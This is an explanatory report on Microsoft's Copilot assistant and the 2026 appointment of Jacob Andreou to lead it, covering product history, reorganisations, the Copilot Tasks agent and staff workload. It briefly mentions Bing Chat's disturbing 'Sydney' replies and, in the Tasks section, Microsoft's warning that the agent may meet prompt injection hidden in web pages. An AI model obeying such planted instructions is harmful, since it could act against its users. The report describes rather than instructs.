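# Jacob Andreou and the rebuilding of Microsoft Copilot

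## What is Copilot, and why did Microsoft think it needed fixing?

Microsoft Copilot is an artificial intelligence (AI) assistant. Microsoft sells one version to businesses as an add-on to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. It offers another version, with a free tier, to anyone with a personal account. In March 2026, chief executive Satya Nadella put Jacob Andreou, who had joined Microsoft only a year earlier, in charge of the Copilot experience for both kinds of customer. Herrera (2026), in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*, found Copilot in the middle of a reset. Fewer than one in twenty Microsoft 365 customers paid for it, and the free version trailed far behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

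### Models, assistants, agents and seats

An AI model is the trained program that underlies a product like Copilot. It takes in text, and often images, and produces a response. The most important ones in this report are OpenAI's GPT models and the Claude models of its rival Anthropic. An assistant is the product people open, such as a chat window or a panel at the side of a Word document. It gives the model standing instructions and connects it to whatever data the user allows. Two assistants that run on the same model can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

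An agent uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. If asked for a budget review, an assistant might draft a paragraph or explain which formula to use, while an agent would open the spreadsheet, pull out the figures, build the slides and return the finished files. The agent also has more chances to go wrong, since a mistake in the spreadsheet ends up in the slides.

A seat is one paid licence for one user. Companies buy seats in bulk, so the number sold is a poor measure of how many people use the product. Analysts at Citi Research wrote that some companies were using only about 10% of the Copilot seats they paid for, according to a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article, *Microsoft’s pivotal AI product is running into big problems*. Jared Spataro, Microsoft's marketing chief for AI at work, disputed that finding and said daily use of the business version had grown tenfold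 in a year, but declined to give specific figures.

### One name, two assistants

The business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, can use an organisation's files, mail and meetings. A salesperson can ask it what a client agreed to last month and get an answer drawn from the correspondence. Consumer Copilot is a general chatbot for personal accounts, which people reach through an app or Microsoft's Edge browser. The Wall Street Journal counted a third family, the Copilots for software developers and IT staff.

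The two main versions of Copilot looked very different and had no common set of features, Warren wrote in *Microsoft appoints a new Copilot boss after AI leadership shake-up* (The Verge, March 2026). Warren also noted that the consumer version, after a redesign in 2024, looked a lot like Pi, the personal assistant made by the start-up Inflection AI. The two were similar because Microsoft had hired much of Inflection's staff that spring.

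Responsibility for Copilot inside the company was split the same way. Rajesh Jha, whose division also made Windows and Office, was responsible for the business version from the start. In March 2024 Nadella hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of both Inflection and the AI lab DeepMind, to run a new division called Microsoft AI. Microsoft (2024) gave that division the job of "advancing Copilot and our other consumer AI products and research". In June 2025 Ryan Roslansky, the head of LinkedIn, took over Office and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app under Jha, according to *Microsoft's Copilot Reorganisation* (2026), an analysis from the software licensing consultancy SAMexpert. SAMexpert counts five restructurings between September 2023 and March 2026, which is a little generous because it includes a branding announcement and the arrival of an engineering executive. Still, Warren's complaint that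 nobody really owned Copilot inside Microsoft is easy to understand, since no single executive below Nadella was responsible for both versions.

### From Bing Chat to Copilot everywhere

Copilot began as Bing Chat, a chatbot that Nadella launched inside Microsoft's Bing search engine in February 2023. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and Nadella was open about targeting Google. "I want people to know that we made them dance," he said in an interview that Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI*, a newsletter post on Copilot's history. A year later, Google's share of searches had barely moved.

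At launch, some users also received long, highly personal and odd replies in which the chatbot used the name "Sydney", an early code name for the product. Microsoft limited the length of conversations for a time, but the chatbot later produced more disturbing replies under the Copilot name (Fortune, 2024).

Microsoft adopted the name in stages, announcing "Microsoft Copilot" as its single AI brand in September 2023 and renaming Bing Chat that November. The name presented the AI as a helper, with a human still in charge. The range also included GitHub Copilot for writing code, Security Copilot for security teams, and Dragon Copilot. In May 2024 Microsoft extended the brand to hardware with Copilot+ PCs, computers with a chip for AI work. Their headline feature, Recall, stored snapshots of the user's screen, and Microsoft had to delay it over privacy concerns. At one point the company offered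 more than a dozen versions of Copilot, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella bet big on OpenAI and Copilot* (Oreskovic, 2026).

Holmes reported in *Microsoft Customers Pause on Office AI Assistant Due to Budgets, Bugs* that by September 2024 the business version of Copilot had met a lukewarm response because of its performance and cost, although many customers still expected it to improve. Microsoft released the consumer redesign the next month. Users complained that the answers had got worse, and some asked for a button to bring back the old version. Mezha (2024), summarising the news site Windows Central, quoted an unnamed employee on the "gap between the ambitious vision and what users actually experience".

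Microsoft kept pushing the consumer version through 2025. In October it began folding Copilot Pro, the paid consumer subscription, into a more expensive tier of Microsoft 365. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Folds AI Service Into Office in Bid to Take on ChatGPT* (2025) described the move as a bet on the reach of Office. The company also hired influencers to promote the chatbot to young people. It spent roughly $60 million on television advertising for Copilot that year, compared with less than $1 million for LinkedIn, its next most advertised brand.

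Microsoft said its whole family of Copilots, including the business and developer products, had 150 million monthly users. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Influencers Try to Make Copilot as Cool as ChatGPT* (2025) compared that figure with ChatGPT's 800 million *weekly* users. Press reports put the consumer chatbot alone at about 20 million users a week, and that number had stopped growing.

### Why the OpenAI partnership did not keep Microsoft ahead

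Microsoft started this race with an advantage no competitor could buy. *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that the company invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed $13 billion. In return, Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products, and businesses that wanted those models from a cloud provider had to use Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. These rights were very valuable in 2023 because GPT was well ahead of every other model.

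Copilot had to compete with OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT. Both ran on the same family of models, so the models gave office workers no particular reason to prefer Copilot, and OpenAI's salespeople were soon calling on the same companies as Microsoft's. The drug maker Amgen bought Copilot for 20,000 staff, but more than a year later its employees were also using ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft reportedly 'struggling' to convince companies to buy Copilot*, which summarised a Bloomberg report. Microsoft's salespeople had expected decades of ties with corporate IT departments to give Copilot the advantage, but those ties could only help get it installed and couldn't make workers use it.

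Then other labs caught up. By early 2025 Claude regularly topped the leaderboards and many businesses preferred it for complex work, while Copilot still ran only on GPT. Microsoft could not easily build a substitute because its contract with OpenAI barred it from training models above a certain size. Suleyman told Kahn that this had confined the Microsoft AI team to small models. The first general-purpose language model the team tested in public, in August 2025, ranked well down the leaderboards, and Microsoft never released it widely.

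Nadella had seen the danger earlier, in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Nadella only minutes before the announcement. Altman was back within five days, but people familiar with Nadella's thinking told Kahn that the episode had left Nadella shaken. Four months later, as a hedge, Microsoft made a $650 million deal for Inflection's staff and technology, but the new team lacked computing power. According to The Wall Street Journal, Microsoft rationed server time so that OpenAI and other Azure customers would have enough. Scott Guthrie, who ran the cloud business, answered that Suleyman's team dated only from 2024 and that data centres take years to build. Both accounts can be true, and either way Microsoft's own models had to wait behind its paying customers.

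The two companies have since loosened the arrangement. Microsoft holds 27% of OpenAI, OpenAI can work with other cloud providers, and Microsoft can use other companies' models, which it began doing inside Office in September 2025. The partnership may still turn out to be a very good investment, since Microsoft's AI business as a whole was on pace for $37 billion in annual sales by the end of March 2026. The harm was mostly to Copilot, which had depended on a single supplier for too long.

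### The case against Copilot by early 2026

Microsoft executives have admitted some of Copilot's faults on the record. The evidence for others comes from leaked messages, unnamed employees and outside surveys.

*How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella* (The Information, October 2026) reports that in the summer of 2025 customers told Microsoft that Copilot was buggy and weak at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, urged Nadella to pay for Anthropic's models in response. According to the article, he won the argument with demonstrations in which those models did better at arithmetic in Excel and made better-looking slides. If so, part of the problem was the model rather than Microsoft's software around it, though the demonstrations came from the person making the proposal.

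Nadella was unhappy with Copilot too. That same summer, he complained in an internal Teams channel that new features for complex Excel work, such as financial models, were coming too slowly, The Decoder reported, citing The Information. In an email to engineers on the consumer version, he wrote that Copilot's links to Gmail and Microsoft's own Outlook for the most part "don't really work". The email became public in December 2025, and a Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment on it to PYMNTS for *Microsoft's Nadella Not Happy With Copilot Development*.

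Hardly anyone disputes that the names are confusing. "The only thing worse than not having a copilot is having more than ..." Judson Althoff, the head of Microsoft's commercial business, told Kahn. Althoff also admitted that Microsoft had rewarded its sales staff for pushing a free version of the business product alongside the paid one, even though only the paid one gave companies what they wanted. Microsoft's own customer surveys had found that the many versions confused people, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. In January, Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, blamed the confusion on "relentless rebranding, repackaging, and false starts."

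Meanwhile, the alternatives were getting better. Recon Analytics, a market research firm, surveyed more than 150,000 people in the United States and found that the percentage of paying users whose main choice was Copilot had fallen by more than a third, from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in late January 2026. The Wall Street Journal described this as a share of Copilot's own subscribers, while SAMexpert treats it as a share of everyone who pays for a chatbot, alongside 55.2% for ChatGPT and 15.7% for Google's Gemini. SAMexpert's reading fits the numbers better because it makes all three figures shares of the same market.

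The most direct threat also came in January 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that could operate office software, including Excel and PowerPoint, and finish whole tasks without supervision. Anthropic had no office suite of its own, but its agent could do the work inside Microsoft's programs that customers had complained Copilot did badly. Investors feared that such agents might hurt the business software industry as a whole, and Microsoft lost $357 billion in market value in a single trading session. Microsoft was already working on something similar, according to a person familiar with the project.

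The split between Suleyman's group and the business groups remained, and current and former employees told The Wall Street Journal that it made a common vision hard to reach. One incident shows how the split could affect users. Around early 2025, Nadella asked the business version of Copilot, inside the Edge browser, for help with a public web page he had open, and it couldn't help. He sent Jha a frustrated email and Microsoft fixed that fault, but users kept running into similar ones.

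Spataro said the separation was deliberate and let people keep work and personal information apart. That is a good reason to store the data separately, but a much weaker one for having two designs and two sets of features. Within six weeks, Nadella had dropped the wider arrangement. On 17 March 2026, he told staff that Microsoft would join the consumer and business efforts and move from "a collection of great products to a truly integrated system", according to the memos that he and Suleyman made public in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Jha, who had run the business side, had announced his retirement five days before Nadella's message. Nadella did not call the old structure a failure, but Warren did, and thought it was hard to interpret the change any other way.

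## Who is Jacob Andreou, and why did Nadella choose him?

In a message on 17 March 2026, Nadella made Jacob Andreou executive vice president for Copilot, in charge of design, product, growth and engineering for what Microsoft calls the Copilot experience. Before joining the company in 2025, Andreou spent eight years at Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, and about two as a venture capital investor. Herrera (2026) profiled him for Fortune on 27 June in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to fix Microsoft’s Copilot*.

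Herrera interviewed Andreou and an old friend of his, quoted investors and analysts, and spoke to current and former employees without naming them. Most of what the public knows about how Andreou works comes from Herrera's article, and later coverage has tended to repeat it with small changes, so several articles can tell the same story and still share one source. For example, Herrera wrote that Andreou and his team had built an agent, Copilot Tasks. The Next Web's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* says Andreou built it. It also gives his previous job at an investment firm as "venture partner", though he was a general partner, which is usually a more senior post.

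### From Snap to Microsoft

Andreou grew up near Vancouver and studied biomedical computing at Queen's University in Ontario. He helped develop software and image-guided methods for removing tumours, and built apps for fun at weekends. His friend Khalid Karim told Herrera that the two of them won nearly every hackathon they entered as students. They won one because Andreou gave the whole pitch from memory after a cloud failure wiped out their materials minutes before a live demonstration. Karim credited their success largely to the way Andreou combined technical work with a good pitch, and people at Microsoft describe him similarly.

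After co-founding ThinkAkili, which made analytics software for online shops, Andreou joined Snap in 2015 as a designer. Snap's revenue was about $3.9 million in the quarter he arrived, and had grown to $1.3 billion a quarter by the time Mathews (2023) reported his departure in *Snap growth executive Jacob Andreou joins Greylock as general partner*. He worked on the company's first advertising units and helped to form its growth team, which studied how many people opened the app each day and what brought them back. He became director of growth in 2017 and took over the product team in 2018, after a redesign of the app.

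Greylock's *Jacob Andreou* (2023), a biography on the website of the venture capital firm that hired him from Snap, credits his growth methods with raising Snapchat's daily users from 80 million to 363 million. Greylock had an interest in presenting its new partner well, and no single executive can account for eight years of an app's growth. The biography is more useful for describing his job, which for most of his time at Snap was running a group of several hundred people who worked on product, design, growth, data science and user research.

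Shortly before Andreou left Snap, he launched My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat that ran on OpenAI's technology. So he had already faced a version of Microsoft's problem of making people want an assistant inside an app they already had, when they could get something similar directly from OpenAI.

Andreou became Greylock's ninth general partner in 2023, at 29. Greylock wanted him to back young consumer companies. According to Herrera, Andreou tried to invest in Perplexity, an AI search company, and Mercor, an AI recruiting start-up, but neither deal went through. He did invest in Lapse, a photo-sharing start-up. His two years at Greylock were too short a time to judge him as an investor.

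Microsoft recruited him in 2025 as corporate vice president of product and growth in Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI. He was already leading the consumer Copilot effort when he was promoted, according to the Seattle technology site GeekWire. The promotion is hard to explain by results, because Kahn found that a major upgrade in 2025, meant to make the consumer chatbot more of a personal assistant, had failed to restart its growth.

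Microsoft gave a more favorable account in January 2026, when it reported that daily users of the Copilot app had nearly tripled in a year. CRN's *Microsoft Reorganizes Copilot Team, Names Jacob Andreou EVP Reporting To CEO Nadella* repeats the figure. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing how many daily users the app had. Either way, the chatbot was still far behind ChatGPT when Nadella promoted Andreou, who had been leading it.

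### Copilot Tasks and the cheeseburger

Copilot Tasks, an agent for personal errands, helped Andreou's reputation inside Microsoft more than any other product. In mid-January 2026, Nadella took a laptop to Building 92 on the Redmond campus, where the Tasks engineers were working, and showed them "Chain of Debate", a program for directing several AI agents at once. He had vibe coded it himself, describing the program he wanted and letting an AI tool write it. "That set the tone for how hard the team was going to push," Andreou told Kahn. Parts of Nadella's prototype later went into Copilot.

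A user of Tasks describes an errand in ordinary language, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out in the background. It has its own computer and browser, and takes screenshots of web pages to work out where to click and what to type. It can run an errand once, at a set time or on a regular schedule. The examples in Microsoft's *Copilot Tasks* (2026) include comparing quotes from local plumbers, turning a course syllabus into a study plan, and rebooking a hotel room when the price drops.

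Early in the year, Andreou tested the tool by having it order a McDonald's cheeseburger to his apartment, across from Microsoft's Silicon Valley campus. He would know the design worked if the agent could place the order by itself and get the food to the right door. The burger was there when he got home. The team had built the tool in about two months, and Herrera reports that the speed impressed Nadella. Microsoft released the tool on 26 February to a small group of testers, with a waiting list for everyone else.

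Ordering a burger is a reasonable first test for an agent like this. The agent has to use a website that Microsoft doesn't control, choose the right item, enter an address and get through the payment page. One wrong step can ruin the order, and anyone can see whether the food arrived. The test showed that the parts of the system could work together outside a laboratory, which is an achievement for a product a few weeks old.

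But one delivered burger is almost no evidence that the agent is reliable. An agent that fails half the time could easily pass a single test, and Herrera gives no count of earlier attempts. Andreou also picked an errand that is easy to describe, and a wrong order would have cost Microsoft only a few dollars. If a business asks an agent to prepare its quarterly accounts, a mistake can cost far more and may go unnoticed for weeks.

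The test was also easier in one respect than what customers would do with the product. According to *Using Copilot Tasks*, Microsoft's support page for the preview, the agent has to ask for approval, or hand control back to the user, before it completes a purchase or sends a name and address to another website. A customer who asks it to order dinner should therefore expect to step in at least once, unless the order is a recurring one that the customer approved in advance. It is unclear from Herrera's account whether Andreou's early version stopped to ask. On the same page, Microsoft warns that some websites restrict automated visitors and that the agent may encounter prompt injection, which is instructions hidden in a web page to trick it. A successful order from a well-known restaurant chain doesn't show how the agent would handle either problem.

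Tasks took "about two months" to reach a preview, which can leave out much of what a finished product needs. Mary Jo Foley, a veteran Microsoft reporter, noted in a GeekWire column published soon after the Fortune profile that Tasks was still in public preview. By then Microsoft had also released Copilot Cowork, a similar agent for business customers. Foley asked whether the two would merge, and Microsoft had no comment.

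Andreou told Kahn in May that Tasks and Cowork showed the newly combined Copilot team working as Nadella intended, because it had built both "in a matter of weeks". But Nadella had already referred to both products as recent announcements in the message that combined the teams, so most of the early work must have come before the merger. Two similar agents, one for each kind of customer, also look more like a product of the old divided structure. The products are better evidence that people at Microsoft could build quickly when they had to.

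### Why Nadella chose him

The official reasons for the promotion are short and vague. In their memos, Nadella wrote that Andreou had "accelerated our user-focused AI-first product making and growth framework" and mentioned his years at Snap, while Suleyman praised his "product instincts, the operational range, and the conviction". Promotion announcements usually contain this kind of praise, so the timing and Nadella's own behaviour are probably better clues to why he chose Andreou.

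Nadella wanted faster work and closer attention to the product, and he had watched Andreou provide both shortly before promoting him. In the autumn of 2025, Nadella handed many of his commercial duties to Althoff so that he could work on AI products. He became so involved with Copilot that people at the company described him as, in effect, its top product manager, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site summarising a report in The Information. In January, he showed his own code to the Tasks team with Andreou in the room. The preview came out at the end of February, and Nadella promoted Andreou 19 days later.

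Employees told Herrera that Andreou had worked directly with the developers on Tasks and that his technical knowledge was one reason colleagues respected him. He seems to work hands-on with AI outside the office too. Karim recalled that Andreou once arrived late to lift weights because he was getting an AI agent to order his taxi to the gym.

This matters more in AI than in most software businesses, because the models change every few months and a manager who doesn't use them will soon misjudge what they can do. Andreou made a similar point about planning when he told Herrera that "a six to twelve month roadmap doesn't really exist" in the way it once did.

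Andreou's years in consumer products are probably the best argument for choosing him, even though most of Copilot's revenue comes from businesses. Microsoft was already good at selling to IT departments, but it struggled to get workers to use what their employers had bought. Snap couldn't rely on IT departments to install its app, so its staff had to give people a reason to open it again the next day, something Copilot lacked.

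Andreou's rise also fits a wider change at the top of Microsoft. Several long-serving executives from its business software divisions have left, and Nadella has given big jobs to younger people, including Asha Sharma at Xbox. Chad Morganlander, a portfolio manager at Washington Crossing Advisors, which invests in Microsoft, told Herrera that the company was "getting rid of multiple levels of bureaucracy".

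Andreou may not have been the only candidate, and others may deserve some of the credit for what has improved. In October 2026 a headline in The Information credited Charles Lamanna with having "fixed Copilot". Lamanna had pressed Nadella to pay for Anthropic's models in 2025, when Andreou was new to the company and working on the consumer side. Nadella did not have to choose between them, because he gave Lamanna some of the responsibility for the technology underneath Copilot. *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) reported that both men gained staff when Nadella rearranged the leadership again on 1 October.

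### What Andreou said he would do

Andreou gave Herrera three main objectives. He wants Copilot to offer a superior AI chat product and to have leading model quality without coming late to the market. He also wants to give customers a trusted, safe and compliant way to use a variety of models.

He attached no numbers or dates to any of these objectives, at least in print. The chat objective is the easiest to check from outside, since surveys and usage figures can show whether people prefer Copilot to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He only partly controls model quality, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Suleyman's separate group build the models. His own teams can decide how quickly a good new model reaches customers and how well Copilot uses it. Safety and compliance are hard for an outsider to measure, and usually get attention only after something goes wrong.

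Investors will judge Andreou mainly on sales, although none of the three is a sales target. Herrera describes Andreou's task as building lasting, high-revenue businesses, which Andreou has not had to do before.

Nadella asked the combined team for a secure Microsoft version of OpenClaw, a free program that turns an AI model into an always-on personal agent. Andreou told Kahn that this is "what a win looks like here."

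In a July memo to staff about the coming super app, he wrote that Copilot had to "earn the right to exist", according to The Information, which saw a copy. He also wrote that Copilot should do "real work" and that his teams had removed features that weren't working, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*. The memo is less grand than the objectives he gave Fortune a few weeks earlier, and it reads more as if he knew what customers had been saying. It also gives his staff a simpler rule for deciding what to cut.

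### The doubts about him

Before Microsoft, Andreou had worked only in consumer technology, apart from his early start-up, ThinkAkili. His lack of experience with software for large organisations is the most serious objection to his appointment. Snap could change its app and see within days whether people liked the result. A bank or a hospital has to control who can see which files, keep records for regulators, and retrain staff when the interface changes. The person who signs the contract may hardly use the product. Critics told Herrera that Andreou still had to prove himself in this market.

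They also said he could be too confident, even when it was not clear that he was right. This is hard to weigh because Herrera gives no example of a decision that went wrong for that reason, but it fits with what his admirers say. One former employee compared him to Bill Clinton for his ability to work a crowd and make each person feel completely engaged. Someone that persuasive can also win support for a weak idea, and colleagues may take longer to notice its flaws.

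Foley raised two further doubts in her GeekWire column. The first was that Andreou came from outside Microsoft, which has a reputation as a place where outsiders often struggle and people who have risen through the ranks do better. The second was that he was hiring from his own background. According to Foley's sources, he was bringing in Peter Sellis, a former vice president at Snap and the chat company Discord, to lead design, growth and engineering under him. The hire adds experience similar to Andreou's own and does little to fill the gap in business software.

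Andreou works with Lamanna and Perry Clarke, who are on the leadership team Nadella set up for Copilot and know Microsoft's business customers and systems well. Surrounding an outsider with veterans is much less risky than putting him in sole charge, though it leaves more room for disagreement about who decides.

Foley also doubted the plan to bring the consumer and business versions of Copilot together. The two share a name but have different data sources and architectures. Microsoft had tried something similar with Teams, its workplace chat and meeting software, but few people took up the free version for personal use.

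The comparison with Teams is weaker than it looks, because most people had no wish to organise their private lives in an office meeting tool and already had other ways to message their friends. In contrast, many people use ChatGPT both at home and at work. The point about architecture is stronger, because a merged product must always keep an employer's documents apart from an employee's personal data, and a mistake could do serious harm.

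Andreou has since answered part of Foley's doubt by launching a combined product within about six months of his promotion. Microsoft began merging the two apps in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Andreou presented the finished super app on 25 September (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI*). But the launch doesn't show whether people want such a product, which was the point of Foley's comparison.

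### Long days in the Copilot teams

Andreou's speed appealed to Nadella, but it has been hard on some of the people who work for Andreou. Current and former employees told Herrera that the new way of working effectively requires some teams to work 12-hour days and is burning people out. Many also described a daily panic about keeping up with Anthropic and the other AI labs. Andreou is said to favour "10x developers", programmers who get ten times as much done as their colleagues, and some groups in the AI lab have shut themselves in offices to write code all day.

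Andreou did not deny that his teams sometimes work very hard. He told Herrera that teams building the best AI products "do have to surge", but that the work should also be sustainable. His example was a team that works hard from Monday to Thursday and then has Friday off for things at home. Four 12-hour days come to 48 hours, a long week but not an extraordinary one in this industry. Whether that is bearable depends on how often the surges come and whether people actually get their Fridays off. The employees who complained of burnout presumably felt they did not get enough rest.

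It is hard to know how common the problem is, because Herrera does not say how many employees complained or which teams they worked in, and Andreou's organisation has more than 11,000 people. Microsoft evidently had a chance to respond to some of the details. When Herrera reported that employees in Microsoft AI used Slack, a competitor's product, for much of their communication, the company answered that Andreou's own staff all use Teams. Herrera printed no such correction about the 12-hour days, which is weak evidence that the claim is true.

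Foley's column for GeekWire took the detail from Fortune and made it a little stronger, so it is not a second source. Foley wrote that Andreou was pushing some employees to work those hours, whereas Herrera had blamed the new order in general. Foley also wrote that Microsoft was notorious for long hours and weekend work before the release of Windows NT and Windows 95, but much less so in recent years. Some of the people now complaining may have joined after that changed.

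This kind of pressure extended beyond Andreou's group. At a March meeting of about 80 developers, Suleyman said that the future of software development meant fewer people working harder with the help of AI agents, according to people familiar with the meeting. *Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026) reports that in November, Microsoft workers published an open letter against what they called the enforced use of AI tools, which they said was "making our morale, work, and products worse". The letter was about the whole company, so it is poor evidence about the Copilot teams, but it is hard to reconcile with Andreou's claim to Herrera that people who use AI every day are "feeling bigger, more productive, and more capable than ever before".

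For customers, the most important complaint is about the products themselves. Some employees told Herrera they worried that the Copilot teams now moved so fast that they risked releasing products that did not meet Microsoft's internal standards. Herrera does not identify any product that broke the rules. But business customers pay Microsoft partly because they expect it to check its products against those standards, and these checks matter more for an agent that can send emails and change files than for a chatbot. Herrera printed no direct reply from Andreou or the company. The closest is Andreou's stated aim of giving customers a safe and compliant way to use different models, which leaves open how much time his teams have to check a product before they release it.

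## What does Andreou control, and what do others control?

Andreou runs the part of Copilot that people see and use, at home and at work, though press coverage often treats him as the head of Copilot and a photo caption in Herrera's profile calls him that. Charles Lamanna runs most of the technology underneath it and, since October 2026, Office and Teams as well. Mustafa Suleyman's division builds Microsoft's own AI models. All three report to Nadella, and nobody below him is in charge of the whole product.

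### The March memos

In the memos that Nadella and Suleyman made public on 17 March, Nadella divided Copilot into four "connected pillars": the Copilot experience, the Copilot platform, the Microsoft 365 apps and the AI models. Andreou got the experience, including its design, product, growth and engineering. Suleyman got the models. Nadella gave the platform and the apps jointly to three executives from the business side: Ryan Roslansky, who ran Office; Lamanna, who ran business applications; and Perry Clarke, who ran the core services behind Microsoft 365. As SAMexpert pointed out, Nadella did not say how the three would divide these responsibilities.

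Nadella did not define the pillars either, but their names suggest what each covers. Suppose a purchasing manager asks Copilot to find the latest contract with a supplier and summarise the changes in a Word document. Andreou's teams would design the window where the manager types the request and decide how the answer looks. The platform would search the company's files and check which ones the manager may open. A model would write the summary, and Word would hold the result. If the summary is wrong, the fault could lie in any of these four areas, and Andreou has direct authority over only the first.

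Andreou is responsible for growth, which means getting more people to use Copilot and keep using it. He doesn't run the sales force, which is part of Judson Althoff's commercial business. Nadella's message also didn't mention GitHub Copilot, Security Copilot or Dragon Copilot, so the "Copilot" in Andreou's title covers fewer products than the brand does.

Other executives also have a say in whether Copilot appears in their products. In May, Asha Sharma announced that Xbox was dropping Copilot on its consoles, according to Windows Report's *LinkedIn’s Former CEO, Ryan Roslansky, Reportedly Now Heads Microsoft Teams*. Herrera credits Andreou with scaling back the Copilot icons that annoyed Windows users, but Andreou presumably needed the agreement of Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows.

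Andreou reports directly to Nadella and has a "dotted line" to Suleyman, his former boss. In most companies, a dotted line means you must consult someone who doesn't set your pay or decide your promotion. SAMexpert advises against reading more into it. Suleyman described a closer relationship in his memo, promising to remain "directly involved in much of the day-to-day operation" of Microsoft AI and to support Andreou in all areas of product strategy. But he wrote that on the day he gave up the product, when he had good reason to reassure his staff. By June, Herrera found that the two organisations were separate but worked closely together.

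Andreou, Suleyman, Lamanna, Clarke and Roslansky also formed a Copilot leadership team. Neither memo named a chair. Suleyman wrote that the team would bring together brand strategy, the product roadmap, models and core infrastructure. So Andreou shares even the roadmap, which a product head would normally expect to control alone.

Microsoft used to divide Copilot by customer and now divides most of the work by layer. Nadella wrote that the boundaries between teams would "simply reflect system architecture and product shape". The new structure lets Microsoft design a feature once and offer it to everyone, whereas the old groups could each build their own. But almost any substantial feature now needs work from several groups whose leaders have equal rank. Nadella has to settle their disagreements because only he has authority over all of them.

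### How Lamanna's job grew

Rajesh Jha could settle many arguments between Windows, Office and the business version of Copilot himself, but he had announced his retirement just before Andreou's promotion, and nobody replaced him. According to *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes*, Clarke, Lamanna, Davuluri and Roslansky would each report directly to Nadella. Jha planned to spend the months until June working out the details, including "decision ownership". So when Nadella put Andreou in charge of the experience, the people running the rest of the business product had not yet agreed on who would decide what.

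Lamanna, who is 38, gained the most from this. He joined Microsoft straight from university, left to start MetricsHub, and returned when Microsoft bought it in 2013. He then worked in the Azure cloud business before moving to business applications (Niiranen, 2026, *The kingdom of Charles the L*). By 2018 he was general manager of PowerApps and Flow, tools that let office workers build simple apps and automate routine jobs with little or no programming. Both later became part of a larger product family, Power Platform.

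Niiranen advises companies on Power Platform and clearly admires Lamanna, but the career is publicly documented. Lamanna spent years selling software to large organisations while Andreou was working on Snapchat.

*Microsoft's Office and LinkedIn chief now runs Teams in latest reshuffle* (Warren, 2026) reported in early May how Microsoft had divided Jha's responsibilities. Roslansky kept Office and gained Teams, in a new Work Experiences Group. Lamanna got a group called Copilot, Agents and Platform, which took in the core services of Microsoft 365, the file storage products OneDrive and SharePoint, and two veteran executives, Jeff Teper and Kirk Koenigsbauer. Clarke, who had run those core services for nearly a decade, became a chief technology officer responsible for how Microsoft 365 and Copilot fit together as a system. The new job was influential, but the core services engineers now worked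 under Lamanna.

Lamanna's group also included BizChat, the chat in Microsoft 365 Copilot that can draw on a company's own data. Many office workers would call this Copilot, and it seems clearly part of the "experience". Warren does not explain how Lamanna's responsibility for BizChat fits with Andreou's. Perhaps Lamanna took the services behind the chat while Andreou kept its design, but an outsider can't tell how they divide authority over it.

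Roslansky held the enlarged job for five months. On 1 October, less than a week after the super app launch, Microsoft announced that he would leave at the end of the year. Sumit Chauhan, who runs Office, and Lan Ye, who runs Teams, began reporting to Lamanna. Jon Friedman, the chief design officer for Microsoft 365, began reporting to Andreou.

Roslansky gave a personal reason for leaving. He wrote that leading the next phase well would mean "being in Redmond full time, every day", and his family lives in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Millward. Andreou lives mainly in the Los Angeles area and gave Herrera his interview at Microsoft's Silicon Valley campus. Either he or Nadella evidently thinks his own job doesn't require being in Redmond full time. Living elsewhere may still put him at some disadvantage, because most of the people he has to persuade work near Seattle.

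Friedman is a useful addition for Andreou. He has been at Microsoft for about 23 years and led design and research there for seven, so he knows the Office products and the people who make them. His move presumably also gives Andreou more say over how Word and Excel look, though the engineers who build them work for Lamanna.

| Part of Copilot | March 2026 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
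| Experience | Andreou | Andreou | Andreou, with Friedman as design chief |
| Platform | Roslansky, Lamanna and Clarke jointly | Lamanna, with Clarke on architecture | Lamanna, with Clarke on architecture |
| Microsoft 365 apps | Roslansky, Lamanna and Clarke jointly | Roslansky | Lamanna |
| AI models | Suleyman | Suleyman | Suleyman |

Lamanna therefore went from sharing a responsibility three ways to running two of the four pillars in a little over six months, while Andreou's part stayed much the same. The October arrangement still appears to be in place, since news coverage from November onwards mentions no new role for either.

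### What the headcounts show

Herrera reported in June that more than 11,000 people worked under Andreou. In October, Lamanna had about 25,000 people, more than three times as many as a year earlier, according to Parekh's summary of the article in The Information. That means Lamanna had fewer than about 8,400 a year earlier, which is fewer than Andreou had in June.

The two figures are four months apart, and the later one includes Office and Teams, which had joined Lamanna's organisation only that month. Many of Lamanna's people also work on things other than Copilot, such as Teams calls, file storage and Dynamics 365, Microsoft's sales and finance software. So the figures don't reliably show how many people each man has working on Copilot, and Lamanna may not have twice Andreou's influence over it.

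It is also unclear how Microsoft has divided the programmers who work on Copilot. In his memo, Nadella put Andreou in charge of engineering for the Copilot experience. But Parekh lists "Copilot engineering" in Lamanna's organisation. 凤凰网's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026), a Chinese news site's retelling of The Information's article, also says that Nadella put thousands of Copilot developers under Lamanna so that they would no longer be spread across Windows and Office. The most likely explanation is that both men have large engineering teams, Andreou's for the app and Lamanna's for the services it depends on.

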